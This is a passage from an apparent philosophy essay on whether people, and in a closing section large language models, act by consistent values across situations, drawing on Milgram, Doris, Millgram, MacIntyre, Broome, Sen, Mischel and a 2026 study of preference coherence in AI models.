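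Sabini and Silver's explanation does little to show that people have the virtues. A person who leaves an injured woman on the floor for fear of looking silly is not compassionate in Aristotle's sense. They also accept that morally insignificant features of a situation affect what people do.

### Perhaps few people are virtuous

The most common reply appeals to the old view that virtue is rare. DePaul suggests that the results are roughly what Plato would have predicted. Aristotle wrote that most people avoid wrongdoing because they fear punishment rather than because it is disgraceful. The Stoics thought virtue even rarer, so Milgram's results would not have surprised them either.

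Aristotle also described people who are neither virtuous nor vicious. A self-controlled person is tempted to do wrong but does right, while a weak-willed person wants to do right but fails. Alfano reports that defenders of virtue ethics have used this distinction to explain Milgram's results. In their view, the participants who wept but kept giving shocks were weak-willed, and their distress was a sign of incomplete virtue. This explains the participants' behaviour better than saying that they had no character, but it doesn't explain much about people who walked past the dropped papers and felt nothing.

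Doris accepts that the experiments can't refute an ideal that hardly anyone reaches. But he argues that treating virtue as so rare makes Aristotelian ethics less appealing, because many philosophers were drawn to it as a realistic account of how people develop and why they act as they do. If only a handful of people are virtuous, virtue explains very little of what people do. Aristotle himself thought that anyone not "maimed" in their capacity for virtue could acquire it through study and care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that defenders of rare virtue still need to explain how the few become virtuous and how everyone else can become at least decent.

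Defenders of the ideal could answer that it is a useful guide even for people who will never reach it. Doris thinks it can also mislead those people, and borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Smith. A perfectly rational man who had just lost a game of squash would shake his opponent's hand. A bad-tempered man might hit his opponent if he got that close, so he should force a smile and leave. He should take the rational man's advice rather than copy him, and good advice depends on knowing what the bad-tempered man is actually like.

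### The same hundred people

Like Milgram's experiment, the other three tested each person in only one situation. Latané and Rodin tested some students alone and different students beside the passive stranger. If the two groups were alike to begin with, we can still infer how some individuals would behave in both situations. About 70% would help when alone and 7% would help beside the stranger, so at least 63% would help when alone but not beside the stranger.

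Webber uses the same figures to divide people into 63% who would help only when alone, 7% who would help either way and 30% who would never help. This assumes that everyone who helped beside the stranger would also have helped alone, which is likely, although nobody checked. On his figures, 37% would do the same thing in both situations. People in Milgram's experiment clearly differed too, since they all faced the same procedure and only some stopped before the end.

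Comparing groups cannot show whether the same people are more helpful in every situation. If the same hundred people went through all the experiments, the seven who went to the injured woman despite the stranger might also be among the ten who stopped when they were late, and among the 35 who defied Milgram's experimenter. People would then differ reliably in compassion, even though most of them became less helpful under pressure. If a different set of people acted compassionately in each experiment, there would be little sign of a global trait. The percentages would be identical in both cases, so only repeated measurements of the same people, like those Hartshorne and May made of schoolchildren, can distinguish between them.

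Some of the non-Jews who rescued Jews during the Second World War may have been among the few virtuous people whom Doris allows for. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that circumstances mattered here too, because the penalty for helping a Jew was death in Poland but not in France or Denmark. Yet the researchers Samuel and Pearl Oliner found a few stable personality types among rescuers who acted without a community behind them. Some of these rescuers had strong empathy for people in general, and others had a long record of social responsibility. Doris distrusts self-reports, but the reviewer replies that the rescuers were describing what they had done over many years and had no particular reason to deceive anyone. This reply seems fair, although people can misremember their past.

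### Declining the invitation

Doris thinks that people who trust their own character run avoidable risks. He imagines a married person whose spouse is away when a colleague, after a long flirtation, invites her to dinner. If she is sure of her fidelity, she will see no harm in going. Doris would advise her to decline by telephone, while it is still easy. She can be certain that she values fidelity and still doubt that she will act on that value after a few glasses of wine.

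His doubts are therefore mainly about conduct. According to the review, he doesn't deny that people's attitudes, goals and values are consistent. By his reasoning, the accountant should turn her brother down as a client while his accounts are still in order, rather than count on being honest once money has gone missing. She could then act on all her values without having a global trait of honesty. Similarly, Harman wants societies to put less effort into moral education and more into institutions that keep people out of situations where they would act badly.

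This works only for dangers that people can recognise in advance. Doris concedes that someone who has read about Milgram is unlikely to be fooled by a very similar experiment, but might still go along with something wrong in a meeting without noticing the resemblance.

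## The case that a well-functioning person lives by different values in different settings

Doris's advice to avoid tempting situations only helps with dangers a person can foresee. Elijah Millgram is more interested in changes that nobody foresees. He argues that people can discard their goals and standards when they move from one part of life to another, and that they need this ability to live well. If he is right, a person who lives by different values at different times may be functioning well.

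### One niche after another

Millgram's *Practical reasoning for serial hyperspecializers* (2009) draws on ecology to distinguish weedy species, which move from one habitat to another, from specialised species, which are closely adapted to one. Its premise is that humans are both, because they specialise "in software". Giraffes took many generations to evolve long necks, but a person can learn new goals, priorities and guidelines within a few years and replace them later.

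For people, a niche is usually a social role. In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram uses his own profession as an example. Academic philosophers know that they have to publish and that nearly all their possible employers are universities, and they know which departments rank highest. These facts change slowly, so it makes sense to plan around them. A philosopher might make it her policy to let the rankings override everything else when she chooses between jobs. If she became a journalist, she would need different policies.

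Children also have to rework most of their goals and their picture of themselves at each stage as they move from primary school to secondary school and perhaps to university and a job. A seven-year-old who planned her whole life and stuck to the plan would do badly.

Douglas (2018), in *Resisting the great endarkenment*, accepts that people specialise to an extreme degree but denies that they specialise in one field after another. Someone who trains as a surgeon at 25 may still be one at 65. Millgram's partial answer is that people can have an ability without needing to use it. For example, the human body can break down its own muscle during a famine, but a good life need not include one. This protects his claim that people can start again with new standards, but not his further claim that human lives normally come in segments, which depends on how often people actually start again.

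### The professor's three policies

Millgram's main example is an imaginary Jewish professor of philosophy in Germany in the 1930s. In his career, the professor follows his doctoral supervisor's advice, doesn't make important decisions because of outlandish rumours, and keeps politics out of his professional choices. These would be reasonable policies for a young academic today.

Then the professor loses the right to hold an academic job. He can no longer use the general post office or employ his cleaner, and the state changes his name. His old supervisor tells him that things are bound to get better, and that something did have to be done about Jewish control of German life. The professor hears outlandish rumours about what happens to Jews after the authorities arrest and "resettle" them. Any of his three policies would now keep him in Germany, where he is likely to be murdered.

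He should obviously drop the policies and leave. Millgram's argument from this case goes roughly as follows:

1. A person can only sensibly adopt a policy for cases she has given some thought to.
2. People sometimes face circumstances they could not have anticipated.
3. They may then have no sensible policy for what to do, or even for recognising that their policies need replacing.
4. Some people respond well anyway, and we think of them as taking charge of their own lives.
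5. A theory that explains agency only by plans and policies therefore leaves out some of the best examples of it.

Millgram concludes that such a theory can be "no more than half of the theory we are after". Bratman's account can explain why staying in Germany, as his policies required, would be the professor's own decision, but it has trouble explaining why fleeing would be. Millgram thinks the decision to flee should be the easier one for a theory of self-government to explain.

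He compares this with a problem about scientific revolutions. If being rational means following the accepted standards of one's science, a scientist who overturns those standards looks merely lucky, and it is hard to see why Einstein deserved a Nobel Prize.

People can also outlive their ideals, as many communists did when communism lost its relevance. Millgram points out that a well-developed ideology usually includes ways to dismiss any objection. Someone who gives up such an ideal can seldom learn from the ideal itself that its time has passed.

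Millgram also cites a real case from a memoir by Z. Chesnow, whose father ran a business in one of the Baltic states. The business was doing very well on military contracts before the Second World War, and he passed up chances to emigrate. He later told his son about a trap in which a monkey reaches through the bars of a cage for a banana and cannot pull its fist out without letting go of the fruit. "I'm the monkey," he said. Neither he nor his wife survived the war.

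Both cases are persuasive partly because we know what happened next. Suppose a professor in another country gave up his career over rumours that turned out to be false. He would have broken the same policies, and we would think him foolish. Millgram's example shows that sensible policies can become disastrous and that a person must be able to abandon them, but it doesn't show how to tell when she should.

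### Could a wiser policy have saved him?

Philosophers often respond to the example by looking for a policy that would have covered it, such as "in an emergency, stop and think again". Millgram replies that even if every situation has a suitable policy, it doesn't follow that one policy suits them all, just as every lock can have a key without any key opening every lock. Stopping to think is the right response to some emergencies and fatal in others. Millgram also points to artificial intelligence researchers, who spent much of the 1980s trying to write rules that would produce intelligent behaviour in any circumstances, an approach the field eventually abandoned. And even if a perfect policy exists, Millgram adds, most people have never heard of it, so it can't explain how they cope.

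He also argues that nobody could even understand a policy for every situation, because each specialised niche has a vocabulary that outsiders can't follow. This argument is weaker, because a patient who knows no medicine can have a policy of asking a doctor without understanding the terms the doctor will think in.

A more promising defence is that people revise their policies gradually. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared human knowledge to a ship that sailors have to rebuild at sea, one plank at a time. The professor could use some of his policies to revise the others until he had replaced them all. Millgram accepts that this often happens, but he stipulates that nothing in the professor's policies prompts him to start revising them. A real professor would surely have had a standing concern for keeping his family alive, and Bratman could say that this concern led him to flee. But the professor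 would still have had to decide whether the danger was real, and his other policies required him to disregard the best evidence that it was.

*One Self per Customer?* quotes Bratman's own answer that a self-governing person faced with such a change would normally draw on "more-or-less methodological policies", presumably policies about how to think, such as checking a rumour when several independent people repeat it. Brent (2018), in a review of the essay collection *Rational and Social Agency*, reports that Bratman also thinks a person who moved successfully from one niche to the next without some stable, plan-like intention would merely have been lucky. Brent grants that Millgram doesn't say how to tell a lucky move from a self-governed one.

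Millgram thinks people have ways of noticing how things are going that don't depend on their policies, such as boredom, frustration and interest. He has his students vote on whether each of several conventional readings of Nietzsche was worth their attention. After a few disappointments they conclude that such readings aren't, although their education had taught them to study philosophers this way. Millgram admits that he has no full account of how these reactions can guide a person without her losing control of her life. Crowe (2018), in *Agency in search of a function*, doubts that we have such a guide. He suggests that Goethe's *Faust*, whose hero curses nearly everything he used to value, may express the thought that we have nothing by which to judge such moments.

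Bratman's reply seems right about part of what the professor needs. A policy of checking repeated rumours has real content and could have led him to the truth. But it would not have settled how many reports were enough, or when to stop trusting a man who had guided him for his whole career. He would have needed judgment to decide those things, and Millgram is right that a theory of policies doesn't explain that judgment.

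Bratman can also point out that he offered one model of self-government and never said it was the only one. Millgram confirms, in his review of Bratman's later book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, that Bratman allows for agents who are not planners at all. So the professor's flight doesn't refute Bratman, but nobody can use his model to show that every agent must have a connected set of policies.

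### What holds a person together may not speak for her

Millgram has three other objections to unified agency, which don't depend on his ecological premise. One is to Bratman's argument that since a person's policies hold her life together, they represent where she stands. Millgram replies that a cover holds a book together without representing its contents, and that the police may hold a state together without speaking for it.

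Millgram imagines spending years of idle summer afternoons working out how he would give away a fortune. He would favour universities that offered him an embarrassing title, such as the Foolish Professorship of Philosophy. This policy might last for decades, and he might act on it if he became rich, but it is a daydream and doesn't express what he values. Bratman could answer that the daydream hardly affects what Millgram does from day to day, so it does little to hold his life together. The comparison with the police is harder to answer, because the police do a great deal to hold his life together.

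Another objection is that children copy conflicting policies from their parents, their friends and television. Bratman counts a policy as speaking for a person only if it doesn't conflict with her other policies of that kind, so a child who has copied from everyone would have very few policies that speak for her. She could sort them out, but Millgram says that this assumes there is already a self to do the sorting, which is what the policies were supposed to explain. This may be less of a problem than he thinks, because a child who has even a few policies that fit together could start from those and gradually reject the ones that clash with them.

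The last objection comes from the Romantics, who worried that a person whose attitudes never conflicted would stop growing. Millgram thinks Frankfurt denied this without a convincing argument, and he adds his own reason for taking the worry seriously. When someone changes direction, her old habits don't disappear at once. A sergeant who leaves the army to teach young children may catch herself barking at them, and she needs to be able to think, "That's not how I do things any more." For a while she has two competing sets of standards, and she can be proud of resisting the old one. This is a good argument that some inner conflict is healthy, but it gives little support to staying divided for life, because the conflict in his example is part of a change and should fade as the new habits settle.

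### Segments and fragments

Millgram thinks a person can be segmented, which is different from being either unified or fragmented, the two options philosophers have usually contrasted. A segmented person is well organised within each stretch of her life. She has policies, follows through on her plans and knows what counts as success, but she has no policy that joins one stretch to the next. A fragmented person lives what Bratman calls a "seriously fractured life". Nobody wants that, so unity can look compulsory if fragmentation is the only alternative. Korsgaard's student Jeremy, who drops each desire for another in a single evening, is fragmented. A woman who works seriously as a philosopher for 15 years and then just as seriously as a journalist is not fragmented, even if she no longer cares about anything she cared about before.

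Millgram thinks people can rightly discard their old goals wholesale, and even most of their memories, if the change helps them flourish in a new niche. He compares a person who does this to a butterfly, which has little in common with the caterpillar it used to be but is still the same animal.

Crowe wonders whether someone like this could be in earnest about her life. He describes Johannes, the narrator of Kierkegaard's *Seducer's Diary*, who avoids every commitment so he can enjoy his life as a spectacle. Johannes doesn't seem to be a segmented agent in Millgram's sense, since he never commits himself, whereas the philosopher who became a journalist was committed to both careers. But other people may find it hard to rely on her if they suspect she could one day discard her commitments to them along with her job.

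Millgram says that segments rarely last less than several years, whereas the accountant's clients, card games and brother all belong to the same week. Millgram accepts that people can occupy several niches at once, that the standards of those niches may not be comparable, and that a person's activities may even work against each other. But he treats the routine switch between work and home as an exception to his main argument. An employee can have one policy for the office, another for his family, and a higher policy of switching between them during his commute, which works because the arrangement is so predictable.

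The accountant's week is predictable too, so Millgram and Bratman could describe it in much the same way. Millgram's best argument is about changes that nobody could foresee. It shows why the accountant might one day need new standards, but not that she is better off with one standard on Wednesday and another on Thursday.

*One Self per Customer?* applies a similar idea to ordinary days. It describes a person's life as several "narrative threads", each with its own history, values and emotional tone. A man can be a doting father at breakfast, an irritable commuter at half past eight and a skilful entrepreneur by nine, usually without noticing the change. The paper objects that Millgram's segments are too separate, because the man has to leave home in time for work, and that takes a plan that belongs to both parts of his life. In the paper's account, the threads also refer to one another and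 sometimes blend, as when an employee brings an unconventional spouse to a conservative office party.

The paper distinguishes this normal variety from disorder by whether a person changes in ways that suit the situation. A manager who gives her children formal warnings for lateness has made a mistake, but her behaviour usually suits the setting. By contrast, the moods of some people with bipolar disorder stay much the same whatever is happening around them. This test is a reasonable way to tell whether someone is coping, but it doesn't show whether the values they switch to are good, since a person could adapt smoothly to a role that nobody should play.

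### J and his trains

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought that people who let each role decide how they think have given up part of what makes them responsible agents. *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency* (MacIntyre, 1999) begins with an imaginary railway official called J. J's teachers taught him that a good person performs his assigned duties and doesn't meddle in what isn't his concern. He was a father, the treasurer of his sports club and, in wartime, a non-commissioned officer. He rose to a railway post where he scheduled trains and dealt with breakdowns.

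Early in his career, J was mildly curious whether his trains carried commuters or holidaymakers, pig-iron or cattle. His superiors told him firmly to attend to his own job, and he got into the habit of not asking. Years later, the trains carried munitions, and Jews on their way to extermination camps. When people questioned him, J said sincerely that he had not known, that it was not for someone in his position to know, and that he had done his duty.

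MacIntyre accepts that a role can require people to ignore certain facts. An examiner should give the prize to the candidate with the highest marks, even if he is arrogant and winning will make him worse. But a clerk in a lost property office is responsible for what follows if he returns a handgun to an owner he knows to be dangerously paranoid, whatever his job requires. People must be able to tell such cases apart, and they can't do so from the rules of the role alone. MacIntyre therefore blames J for never asking whether the standards of his job were good.

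A person can ask that question only if she thinks of herself as more than the sum of her roles. MacIntyre says this takes two virtues. Integrity means having the same character in different social settings. Constancy, which he defines more narrowly than the Stoics did, means pursuing the same goods over long periods even as the settings change. She also needs people she can test her judgments with, since otherwise she can't tell a justified objection from stubbornness.

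MacIntyre thought modern societies make it difficult to stay consistent across situations because they divide life into compartments, each with its own rules about which considerations count. In the 1970s he took a small part in a study of American electric power companies. Executives gave somewhat different answers to much the same questions depending on whether they answered as executives, parents or concerned citizens, and they seemed unaware of it. They could seriously consider reducing total electricity use when answering as citizens, but not as executives. MacIntyre calls this an incidental discovery and gives no figures, so it illustrates his idea but doesn't show how common such people are.

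He adds the example of a scientist at a company whose chief executive exaggerates her results to support the share price. At work she has to keep quiet about this. If she falsified the same results in a journal, other scientists would expel her from the profession. At a party she can lie freely to escape a bore. She follows three different ethics of deception, often without noticing the switch.

MacIntyre argues that such people share the blame for their divided lives, even if they have nowhere to question the rules they live by. Even a ticket-seller has to decide whether to do her job cheerfully or sullenly, and decisions like this lead naturally to the question of whether she should be doing it that way at all. Never going on to ask that question takes a peculiar kind of self-discipline. A person who holds incompatible attitudes must also learn not to consider them together. This argument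 is convincing for people who avoid awkward questions, but less so for people to whom the questions never occurred, which may have been true of some of the executives.

J complicates MacIntyre's case because, unlike the executives, he followed one principle everywhere. He did what his role required, and he could proudly defend this as the best way to live. MacIntyre thinks this makes him more responsible than people who drift between compartments. But it also makes him, in one sense, very consistent, even though he lacked any value that could have led him to refuse a role.

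The accountant would fail MacIntyre's test of integrity, but she is better placed than the executives because she knows that her standards differ between settings and could try to justify the difference. MacIntyre would want her to justify it in front of other people, and she might struggle to explain her card games to her clients.

J and the professor had similar policies, in that each ignored the facts that mattered most. J ignored what his trains carried, and the professor ignored rumours and politics. Millgram and MacIntyre agree that a person must be able to stand apart from the policies of her role, and that doing so can bring inner conflict. MacIntyre thinks she can then rely on an idea of what makes a good human being, which applies in every role. But Millgram doesn't expect any one set of standards to work across niches, so he thinks she has to rely on her ability to respond well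 to what she finds.

J is the harder case for Millgram, because J's successful career gave him no reason to feel frustrated. Millgram could say that J's early curiosity was a signal worth following, but J had long since learned to ignore it. MacIntyre has more trouble with the professor. He advises people to test their judgments against those of reliable co-workers, family and friends, but the professor did ask someone he trusted and got terrible advice. MacIntyre concedes that the people we consult can strengthen our errors, so the professor would also have had to judge for himself whom to believe.

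## When different behaviour in different situations counts as inconsistent

Whether J, the railway official in MacIntyre's example, acted consistently depends on how we describe his conduct. He did his duty in every role he held, so he was consistent all his life if "doing what my role requires" counts as one way of acting. But if the question is whether he looked after the people in his charge, he may have done so as a father and certainly didn't on the railway, which would make him inconsistent.

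Nearly all conduct can be described finely enough to count as consistent or coarsely enough to count as inconsistent. An accountant who always tells clients the truth about their books and always cheats her friends at cards is consistent if these are treated as two separate rules, but inconsistent if all that matters is whether she deceives people. Two people who disagree about whether she is consistent can't settle the question until they agree which differences between situations matter. Decision theorists call this the problem of individuating options, and they have mostly studied it through much smaller choices than hers.

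### Maurice's holiday

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) examines in detail the philosopher John Broome's example of a traveller called Maurice. Given a choice between Rome and staying at home, Maurice stays at home because cities bore him. Given a choice between Rome and mountaineering, he chooses Rome because mountaineering frightens him. One would therefore expect him to choose home over mountaineering, but he goes mountaineering because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over mountaineering, since visiting Rome is a cultured thing to do.

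Maurice's preferences are circular, like those of someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. Decision theorists usually require preferences to be transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. They often add that other people could exploit someone with circular preferences. Yet Maurice can give a sensible reason for each of his choices.

The usual solution is to say that he has four options rather than three, because staying at home is a different thing to do when he could have gone mountaineering. He then ranks them like this:

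1. staying at home when he could have gone to Rome;
2. going to Rome;
3. going mountaineering;
4. staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering.

This list has no circle in it, but anyone with circular preferences can use the same trick. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who only wants a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. If he claims that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are separate options, his preferences are no longer circular either. If people may split options like this whenever they like, nobody can violate transitivity.

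Broome used this result against followers of David Hume. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) describes a moderate Humean as someone who thinks that some combinations of preferences are irrational but no single preference is. If people can redescribe every combination until it is consistent, a moderate Humean can't call any combination irrational. Broome concluded that a moderate Humean must either allow every pattern of preferences or accept that some single preferences are irrational.

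### Differences that justify a preference

Broome's rule is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also gave a second version, which lets people divide options as finely as they like but requires them to be indifferent between two options unless some difference between them justifies a preference. Both versions have the same effect. If refusing the mountains really is cowardly, that makes staying at home worse, so Maurice may treat staying at home after refusing them as a separate option. Herb may not treat Fiat as a different option when Volkswagen is also on the list, because Volkswagen being there doesn't change what Fiat shares will earn him.

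This rule gives the answers most people would give, but applying it requires a judgement about what is worth caring about, which consistency alone can't supply. Filipović shows that this judgement can quickly become difficult. Suppose Maurice would spend his week at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly for having turned down the real ones. Whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different option depends on whether it is reasonable for him to mind, and the rule gives us no way to find out. Filipović also doubts that Broome can explain why feeling silly should count when Herb's hatred of certain match-ups doesn't. Herb seems easier to judge by his own aims, because he only wants a high return and his hatred doesn't affect it. If he also wanted to avoid investments he hated, he would be much more like Maurice.

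The philosopher James Dreier tried to do without a list of acceptable reasons. He proposed asking Maurice to imagine staying at home without any cowardice, and to compare that with mountaineering. If Maurice prefers staying at home in this imagined case, he has a transitive ranking. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or didn't care, he is irrational.

In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) replies with another traveller, Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She chooses the mountains over staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome over the mountains because she loves Rome even more. But she chooses staying at home over Rome, because going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She fails Dreier's test, since she prefers skiing to staying at home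 anyway, yet her choices make as much sense as Maurice's.

Dreier could instead ask her about homesickness, the difference she gives as her reason. If she didn't get homesick, she would presumably choose Rome over home and so pass the test. Mamou considers a broader repair that would require people to check every imaginary comparison, and objects that this is too demanding. Asking about one stated reason is much less work, but it still doesn't deal with Herb, who, as Filipović points out, could sincerely have all the imaginary preferences he needs.

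Mamou thinks decision theory assumes that the description of a choice includes everything relevant to the person choosing, so we need another theory to determine which descriptions are legitimate. Filipović doubts that any such theory will be satisfactory. If the person's own concerns determine what counts as a difference, almost everyone will count as consistent. If something else determines it, we need a theory of what people ought to care about. He suggests that we treat Maurice as having only three options, admit that his preferences are circular, and deny that transitivity is a requirement in every domain of life. Transitivity might then be a rule for investors but not for people choosing holidays. But someone would have to say where one domain stops and the next begins, which is much the same problem.

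### The guest who never takes the largest slice

The economist Amartya Sen raised a similar difficulty about choices from menus of different sizes. A polite guest never takes the largest slice of cake. If her host offers a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. If the host also offers a large slice, she takes the medium one. Adding the large slice reverses her choice between the other two, even though she doesn't take it.

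Many economists had treated this kind of reversal as a sign of inconsistency. They held that someone who picks an option from a long menu should also pick it from a shorter menu that still includes it. The guest breaks this rule while following a steady principle. Mamou recounts a version in which politeness makes a guest's choices circular. She leaves the other item for her friend, and so picks a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple, and a small apple over a big one.

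In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concluded that the idea of judging whether choices are consistent from the choices alone is "essentially confused". An observer also has to know something else, such as the person's aims, values or norms. Critics have replied that Sen's example of the guest choosing a slice only works because it leaves out a feature she cares about, and that "the largest slice on the plate" should be part of the description. Adding it removes the apparent inconsistency, but the critics thereby concede Sen's main point, because nobody could know to include that feature without knowing why she chose as she did.

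A menu can also change a choice by giving information. In an example from 1957, a diner orders chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also has frog's legs. He may reasonably think a kitchen that can prepare frog's legs can also cook a steak well.

Suppose the accountant travels at a client's expense. If the client offers her two hotels, she books the cheaper one. If the client also offers a third, more expensive than either, she books the middle-priced one. She follows the same rule both times, which is never to take the most expensive thing a client offers. But someone who saw only her receipts might think that she had become greedier or changed her mind about the hotels.

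### Which differences can the accountant appeal to?

Broome's rule leads to different conclusions in the cases of the accountant's brother and her card games. If her brother's creditors are likely to hurt him, she has a good reason to treat lying to them as different from lying to a client. Her reason is much weaker if they only want his address to send him a bill.

Cheating at cards is harder to justify. Small stakes make it less harmful than falsifying accounts, but that doesn't make cheating better than playing fairly. Her friendship with the other players seems to count against it. She would have a better case if everyone at the table cheated and knew the others did, because cheating would then be part of the game, much like bluffing. Otherwise, by Broome's rule, she is probably treating similar occasions as different without a good enough reason.

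People who disagree about what is good would also disagree about which options count as different. Under Broome's rule, a difference counts only if it makes an outcome better or worse. The Stoics thought virtue was the only good. If they had used Broome's rule, neither the size of a bribe nor a threat to the person who refused it could have made taking the bribe a different option. They could expect one standard to cover so many situations partly because they thought few differences between situations mattered.

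### If this situation, then that behaviour

Psychologists faced this problem when deciding whether children who behave differently in different places have a settled personality. Walter Mischel led the situationist movement in psychology with a 1968 book, but in 1973 he complained that readers had wrongly taken him to mean that people show no consistency. He later developed, with Yuichi Shoda and others, the theory that a personality is a stable pattern of "if this situation, then that behaviour".

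The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Mischel and his colleagues watched children at a summer treatment camp. They recorded how aggressive each child was in several kinds of situation, such as when another child teased or approached him, or when an adult counsellor warned him. The children tended to behave differently from one situation to the next, and the situations that made them aggressive varied from child to child. Unlike some of the others, one child was unlikely to become verbally aggressive when another child teased him.

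A researcher who only counted each child's aggressive acts would miss which situations provoke them. Two boys could have the same total even if one lashes out at children who tease him and the other at adults who warn him. Both are inconsistent if we expect an aggressive child to be aggressive in every situation, but a counsellor who knew their patterns could predict each boy's behaviour fairly well.

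Mischel and Shoda explained these if-then patterns by a system made up of a person's beliefs, desires, goals and ways of interpreting events. Different situations activate different parts of the system, so a person's behaviour can change while the system stays the same.

They also thought researchers should sort situations by what they mean to the person. A man who feels criticised at both the bowling alley and the office may defend himself in the same way in each, though an observer who sorts situations by place may see nothing in common between them.

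This makes the theory more plausible but also easier to abuse. If every occasion can have its own "if", some list of them will fit any child's behaviour, just as Herb's extra options fit any set of preferences. The theory is informative only when the same pattern recurs and each "if" is broad enough to cover occasions the researcher hasn't yet seen.

The accountant's behaviour could be explained in two ways: she is honest with people who depend on her, or she is honest when she is being paid. Both explanations fit how she behaves with clients and at cards. But if her friends asked her to be the card club's unpaid treasurer, she would keep exact books according to the first explanation, and might not according to the second. If an explanation predicts such cases correctly, we learn something about her from it that we could not learn from a list of her past acts.

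The theory doesn't refute Doris's claim that most people lack global traits. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the pattern could consist entirely of local traits, and even if some people's patterns extend widely, those patterns may not be virtues. The psychologist John Johnson complained in 1999 that the theory only gives new names to things everyone already knew, such as beliefs and desires. His criticism of the vocabulary seems fair, but recording behaviour separately for each kind of situation is still useful.

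### Consistent by her own lights

The philosopher Rachana Kamtekar used a related idea in 2004 to defend the traditional virtues against Doris and Harman. She held that virtue requires consistency across situations, but that this means consistency with the person's own outlook, which their values, goals and plans have shaped. Conduct that looks erratic to an observer may make sense to the person acting.

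This is a good reply to an experimenter who decides in advance what a compassionate person would do and counts anyone who acts differently as inconsistent. It helps less with the dime study, because hardly anyone would give finding a dime as a reason for helping. If finding the dime does make the difference, people are inconsistent by their own standards as well as the experimenter's.

Kamtekar's standard can rule something out only if a person can fail to live up to her own outlook. The accountant fails if she thinks cheating is wrong everywhere and cheats anyway. But if she could revise her outlook after each game to fit what she did, she would count as consistent whatever she did. She should therefore be able to say beforehand which differences between situations would matter to her.

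Mischel and Shoda's account supports something closer to stability than to the Stoic ideal of constancy. A boy who always attacks other children when they tease him and always obeys adults has a stable pattern of behaviour, but he needn't be following any single standard.

Kamtekar comes much closer to rescuing it. The Stoics also expected one standard to produce different acts, as a good archer aims differently in a crosswind. Kamtekar adds that virtue requires the practical wisdom to deliberate well about what makes for a good life, so not every outlook qualifies. Without that requirement, Atreus would pass, since murdering his nephews fits his outlook. He is excluded mainly by this requirement, as he was by human nature for the Stoics, and very little by the test of consistency with his own outlook.

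### Making the difference larger

We can test a person's explanation of her conduct by changing the feature of the situation that she says matters. If the accountant lies to her brother's creditors because he is in danger, she should be at least as willing to lie when the danger is greater. If she would lie to save him from an embarrassing telephone call but not from a beating, her explanation must be wrong or incomplete.

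In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a test of this kind on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Mazeika and colleagues had argued in 2025 that such models have coherent preferences, and that these become more coherent as the models become more capable. They had asked models to choose between two statements about the world at a time, and a single scale of value fitted the choices well. Ajayi and colleagues objected that a scale that fits a fixed set of choices may not predict new ones.

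For each statement taken from the earlier work, an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote six variations, three worse and three better, by changing one relevant feature. The instructions allowed a change from a poor generator to an excellent one, but not from one generator to five. Each statement and its six variations formed a "ladder". People reviewed the variations, and another model, GPT-5.5, then checked that the steps went in the intended order. Of the 146 ladders, 100 remained.

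The researchers had each model compare every rung of each ladder with the same 30 outside statements. They ran each comparison 20 times, reversing the order of the two options half the time, and recorded how often the model chose the rung. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model produced 3,000 series of seven results, one for each rung. A series passed if the model never chose a better rung less often than a worse one. The table shows the percentage of series that passed for each model tested both with and without reasoning, which lets the model work through the question before it answers.

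| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

They tested four other models either with or without reasoning, but not both. Without reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%, Ministral 3B scored 58.2%, and GLM-4.5 Base, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, scored 10.1%. With reasoning, Mistral Small scored 59.8%.

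Reasoning helped all three GPT models a great deal, but it made little difference to Nemotron and lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score. Larger models didn't reliably do better either, since GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in both settings. The GPT models date from March 2026, so later ones may behave differently.

A different ranking of the rungs wouldn't easily excuse a model's failures. Models asked to compare two rungs of the same ladder directly chose the better one about 97% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99% of the time, yet it passed only 41.3% of the series against outside statements. Some failures may form a circle like Maurice's, in which a model prefers an improved rung to the original, the original to an outside statement, and the outside statement to the improved rung. Maurice could explain his circle by his fear of being a coward, but it is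 hard to think of a similar explanation for the models.

But the test is very strict. If a model chose one rung 10 times out of 20 and the next rung 9 times, the whole series failed. Most series still rose overall, so the models were clearly responding to the improvements, though unevenly. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that some neighbouring rungs may also have been too similar for the models to tell apart.

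A model could also pass without responding to the improvements, because a level series never falls. Opus 4.6's results were unusually flat. With reasoning, it had the highest score in the table but the smallest share of series with a statistically clear upward trend, at 58%. This flatness makes its high score weaker evidence that its values are coherent, though it isn't necessarily a fault, since some outside statements may be better than every rung of a ladder.

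Models did best on statements about life and species, and worst on personal freedom and religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in the text they learned from. This is a reasonable guess, but the pattern comes from only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

### Changing what shouldn't matter

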